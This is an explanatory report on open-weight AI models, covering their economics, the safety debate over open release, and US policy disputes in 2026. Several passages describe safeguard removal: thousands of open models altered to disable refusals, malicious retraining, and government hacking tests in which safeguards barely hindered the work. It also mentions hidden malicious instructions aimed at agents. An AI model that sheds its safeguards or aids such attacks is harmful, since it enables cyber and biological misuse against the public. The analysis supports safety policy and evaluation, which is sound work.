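Prices suggest that open AI partly weakens the hold of a few firms. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $50 for Claude Fable 5. The two models are not equally capable, so the gap exaggerates the saving. But any host can offer an open model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Hosts must still pay for chips, so open models probably hurt companies that mainly sell access to models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, more than they hurt Nvidia or Amazon, which earn money from computing whichever model people choose.

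In the survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common obstacle was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27 percent named, while 17 percent complained of poor model performance. That fits Whittaker's argument. But teams that had given up on open models cited cost about as often as those that had stayed. They complained more about operating the models, which better tools could fix, and Current AI promised to fund tools. The figures don't show where the models run. A company that uses open weights on Amazon's cloud counts as an adopter, so a better measure would be the share of use on machines outside the largest clouds.

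Running costs may matter more in the long run. Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months. On the index Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. If models that run on small machines keep improving, a school or ministry could do most of its AI work on equipment it owns, and control of the large data centres would matter less to it. Whittaker's objection would still apply if users always want the newest and largest models.

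The most direct evidence would come from customers trying to leave a supplier. On 3 August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Google as the most-requested provider on OpenRouter, and on 16 August it raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Other companies can host DeepSeek's open models, so its customers could switch hosts and keep the same model. If many of them did, openness gave them real bargaining power, but if most stayed and paid, convenience kept them with DeepSeek as effectively as a closed licence would have. OpenRouter's customers use a service made for switching, so they would probably move more readily than a hospital or a tax office.

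Current AI could run a similar test on its own products. It could move Alpha Chat to a second host, replace Apertus with another model, and get Suno Sutra working on a board without an Nvidia chip. It could then publish how long each change took and what it cost.

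## Does open release make AI safer or easier to misuse?

Anyone can download an open model and run it without its maker's permission, including ministries and criminal gangs. Current AI's leaders argue that openness makes AI safer because more people can find its faults. Government testers and some AI companies worry that open release puts dangerous abilities beyond anyone's control. The danger grows with the model's ability, so it is much greater for the strongest open models than for anything Current AI has released.

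### The argument from examination

On safety, Bdeir argues in the interview Graham edited that outsiders cannot examine a closed system's mistakes. Suppose a police force uses a model to summarize witness statements, and one summary names the wrong man. If the weights are public, an expert working for him can run the same statement through the same model, change only his name, and see whether the result changes. If the model is closed, the expert depends on its owner to run that test, and the owner may have replaced the model since.

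To settle such a case, the expert would need both the model's weights and the instructions the police gave it. Public release isn't strictly necessary, because the owner could give an auditor private access, but the owner could then choose the auditor and set the terms. Bdeir's argument therefore shows that independent access is needed, and open release is the simplest way to guarantee it.

Current AI promised at its launch that open tools would make AI "more transparent and secure", which is easier to defend than a similar claim about open weights. A published auditing tool helps people who check AI systems and is of little use to attackers. Publishing a tool's code makes it transparent almost by definition, but its security depends on whether people look for faults and fix them.

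Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, welcomed the launch as part of a change in attitudes to open-source AI. She said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that "open source AI was framed as a risk" at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In Paris fifteen months later, she saw growing recognition that openness was essential to safety. Mozilla had campaigned for that change, so she was not a neutral observer, and a change in governments' attitudes is not evidence that the risk had fallen.

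### Bdeir and the Columbia Convening

Part of that campaign was the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The French government co-sponsored it as a step towards the Paris summit, and France's AI minister gave the closing remarks, according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*. Bdeir, who was then at Mozilla and later took over Current AI, was one of three lead authors of the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). The proceedings are one of the fullest statements of the case for openness.

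The proceedings give some practical reasons why openness helps. Researchers can study what happens inside an open model and measure safety more precisely. An evaluator needs a system's probability scores to judge how well it separates harmful from harmless text at every possible setting, and some closed services did not supply them. A developer who controls the whole system also avoids having a supplier's update suddenly change its behavior.

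François and colleagues also compare open models with open-source security software, which both defenders and intruders use. They quote officials at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, who describe a general consensus that such tools help defenders more than they help adversaries, who would often get them anyway. The comparison works best for software flaws and less well for dangers that have no quick fix, because a tool that exploits a software flaw loses much of its value once people install the fix.

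According to the proceedings, there were few safety tests for languages other than English or for images and sound, and AI agents had limited defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Closed services usually come with some safety filters, while a developer using an open model has to assemble filters that often don't work together. Current AI's first grants, which include African-language datasets and auditing tools, could help fill some of these gaps.

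### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use, ban users, fix faults for everyone at once and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the company can't enforce any of these measures on people who run their own copies. The model's training to refuse remains in the weights, but users can remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards.

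Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users have neither the skill nor the desire to do this. They are concerned about highly motivated attackers. But the skill required is a weak barrier, because one capable person can alter a model and share it with people who couldn't alter it themselves. Hosting sites can take such copies down, which stops some casual misuse but doesn't affect copies already on private machines.

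An open release is also permanent. A company that misjudges a closed model can correct the mistake the next day, but the developer of an open model has to judge in advance what people will do with it for years, including with tools that don't exist yet. That is a strong reason to test open models at least as thoroughly as closed ones before release.

Users can sometimes talk closed models past their safeguards, and thieves could steal the models' weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face arose from models that OpenAI was running on an internal test of hacking ability. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that the incident did not concern open weights. Keeping weights private does not prevent such failures, but it leaves a company with ways to respond to them.

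### What tests of open models have found

Some of the clearest measurements come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that usually take an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

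A second test measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. The testers simulated a company network of about 20 machines and designed a 32-step attack on it, which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Overall, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

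The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the results exaggerate how well the models would do against a well-defended company. But the testers did little to draw out the open models' full ability, so the results probably understate it slightly. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. A full attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so openness also made the attempt cheaper.

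AISI and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3, the Chinese model that unsettled Silicon Valley in July. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks, The Decoder reports. One test measured how far a model could get towards a working attack using 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 could not complete the hardest levels, but its safeguards did not block the work.

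A pilot study comparing how open and closed models respond to terrorist misuse also found weak safeguards in general and almost none on altered open models, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

The evidence on biological weapons is more complicated. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to such weapons. But leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI also retrained its model to behave as badly as possible and reported that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Although OpenAI was assessing its own product, this is the right kind of test because it measures what an attacker could turn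 the model into, rather than how reliably the original refuses harmful requests.

The most promising safeguard may be to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since a user can't easily recover knowledge that a model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. Fully open models have an advantage because outsiders can check what was left out instead of relying on the developer's account.

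### Marginal risk and the 4.4-month lag

None of these results measures what researchers call marginal risk, the harm that a particular open release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. If closed models become able to find a new type of security flaw at the start of January, open models would be able to do it by about mid-May. Until then, attackers have to use a service that may refuse their requests, report them or close their accounts, while defenders can use the same service to find and repair flaws. The first open model with the ability lets attackers avoid those controls, so its marginal risk could be large. A second, equally capable open model released in June would add very little risk, because attackers would already have the first.

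The lag therefore gives defenders time to prepare, but they can't count on exactly 4.4 months. Mozilla derived that figure from the length of software tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI's average of about four months comes from a general index of ability. Neither measures biological or hacking skill. Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Catching up seems unlikely if open developers make some of their progress by training on closed models' answers, but the estimate shows how much the lag could change.

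Judging each release separately can also miss risk that builds up across releases. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of a certain attack by 5 percent over the one before, each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the chance by 63 percent. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect. One remedy is to measure each release against a fixed starting point as well as against the latest competing model.

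By either measure, Current AI's releases so far add almost nothing to the risk of misuse. Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, which Swiss public institutions had already released, so an attacker doesn't need Current AI to get it. Someone planning a cyberattack would also almost certainly choose Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 over Apertus. Kimi K3 is the largest open-weight model, though size is only a rough guide to ability. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* calls the latest version of Apertus one of the largest fully open models in the world, but few models are fully open.

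This could change if Current AI released much stronger models or helped fund others to do so. Its budget is small, so it is unlikely to release such models itself.

### Privacy and monitoring on an offline device

Because Suno Sutra works offline, a woman with impaired sight can ask it to describe a letter from her hospital without sending the letter to a company. Working offline also means that nobody finds out if another user asks it for help with a crime. Current AI could not monitor the second user without collecting information about the first. AISI lists private hosting as a benefit of open models and the lack of monitoring as a risk.

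On a device this small, privacy probably outweighs the risk of misuse, since the models that fit on it are unlikely to give a criminal much help. Undetected mistakes are a bigger concern. If the device misreads the dose on a medicine bottle, its makers learn of it only if somebody tells them, and a correction reaches only the devices whose owners install it. A button for reporting bad answers would help without making everyone else give up their privacy.

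Alpha Chat is different because Current AI and its partners run it as a service. They can filter requests and block users, as the owner of a closed model can, even though the underlying model is open. But the button that deletes a user's data limits how far back the operators can investigate.

### The debate in Washington

The American debate in 2026 was mainly about Chinese models far more capable than Apertus. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered restricting several Chinese laboratories in 2025. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and a senior White House official accused the company of training the model on answers from Anthropic's models. This practice, known as distillation, raises questions of competition and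 ownership that are separate from whether people can misuse the finished model.

On 24 July a group including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla published Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Current AI is not listed as a signatory, although Mozilla and Hugging Face both contributed to Alpha Chat.

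Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never called for a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using open models would do little to prevent misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

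Both sides had money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that stricter scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern, since he speaks favorably of plans that would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities, probably including Apertus.

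The Trump administration changed direction more than once on safety-testing open-weight models. On 4 August it told leading companies that it would not test them, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary testing. The second position makes more sense because open-weight models, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be dangerous.

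Congress has considered both promoting and restricting open models. One bill would encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). A Senate draft reported in September would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-October, the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models or put the Chinese laboratories on its trade blacklist over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In December, a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

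### Current AI's missing safety documents

Current AI does not appear to have published a release policy, a risk assessment or safety test results for Alpha Chat, though it may have such documents internally or somewhere hard to find on its website. EPFL's list of the criteria Current AI used to choose Apertus doesn't include safety testing either, although "governance" might cover some of it.

The gap matters little for catastrophic misuse because Apertus is so much weaker than its rivals. It matters more for everyday use, since Alpha Chat's users could ask about medicines, debts or suicidal thoughts in languages that have few safety tests. Current AI could test a few hundred such questions in several languages and publish the failures at modest cost. It could also state in advance what would make it hold back a future release, which should be easy to justify since it asks others to open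 their systems to examination.

### Attackers, defenders and the tests that could decide

The central disagreement is over whether wide access to a capable model helps defenders more than attackers. The open letter's signatories believe it does. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as his main example. He argues that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus fairly quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Software companies can often repair a flaw in days, so the answer may differ between fields. If so, a single rule for all open models would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

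Testing a model before release could help show whether releasing it openly would make misuse easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends measuring the harm an open model could do after someone retrains it for malicious use. Testers could give one group the altered model and another group only the tools already available, then compare how far each gets on a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. If the groups did equally well across many such tests, the case for restricting that model would be weak. If the group with the model did much better on biology tasks, that would be a strong reason to withhold the weights, even if the model were harmless in other fields.

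Records of real incidents would help with the rest. Investigators could publish how often attackers used open models, whether a closed service would have stopped them, and how often outside researchers with access to weights found faults the developer had missed. Attackers who run models privately leave fewer traces, so the records would undercount their attacks. Current AI could add evidence on whether openness improves safety by paying outsiders to examine Alpha Chat, then publishing what they find and how quickly it fixes the faults.
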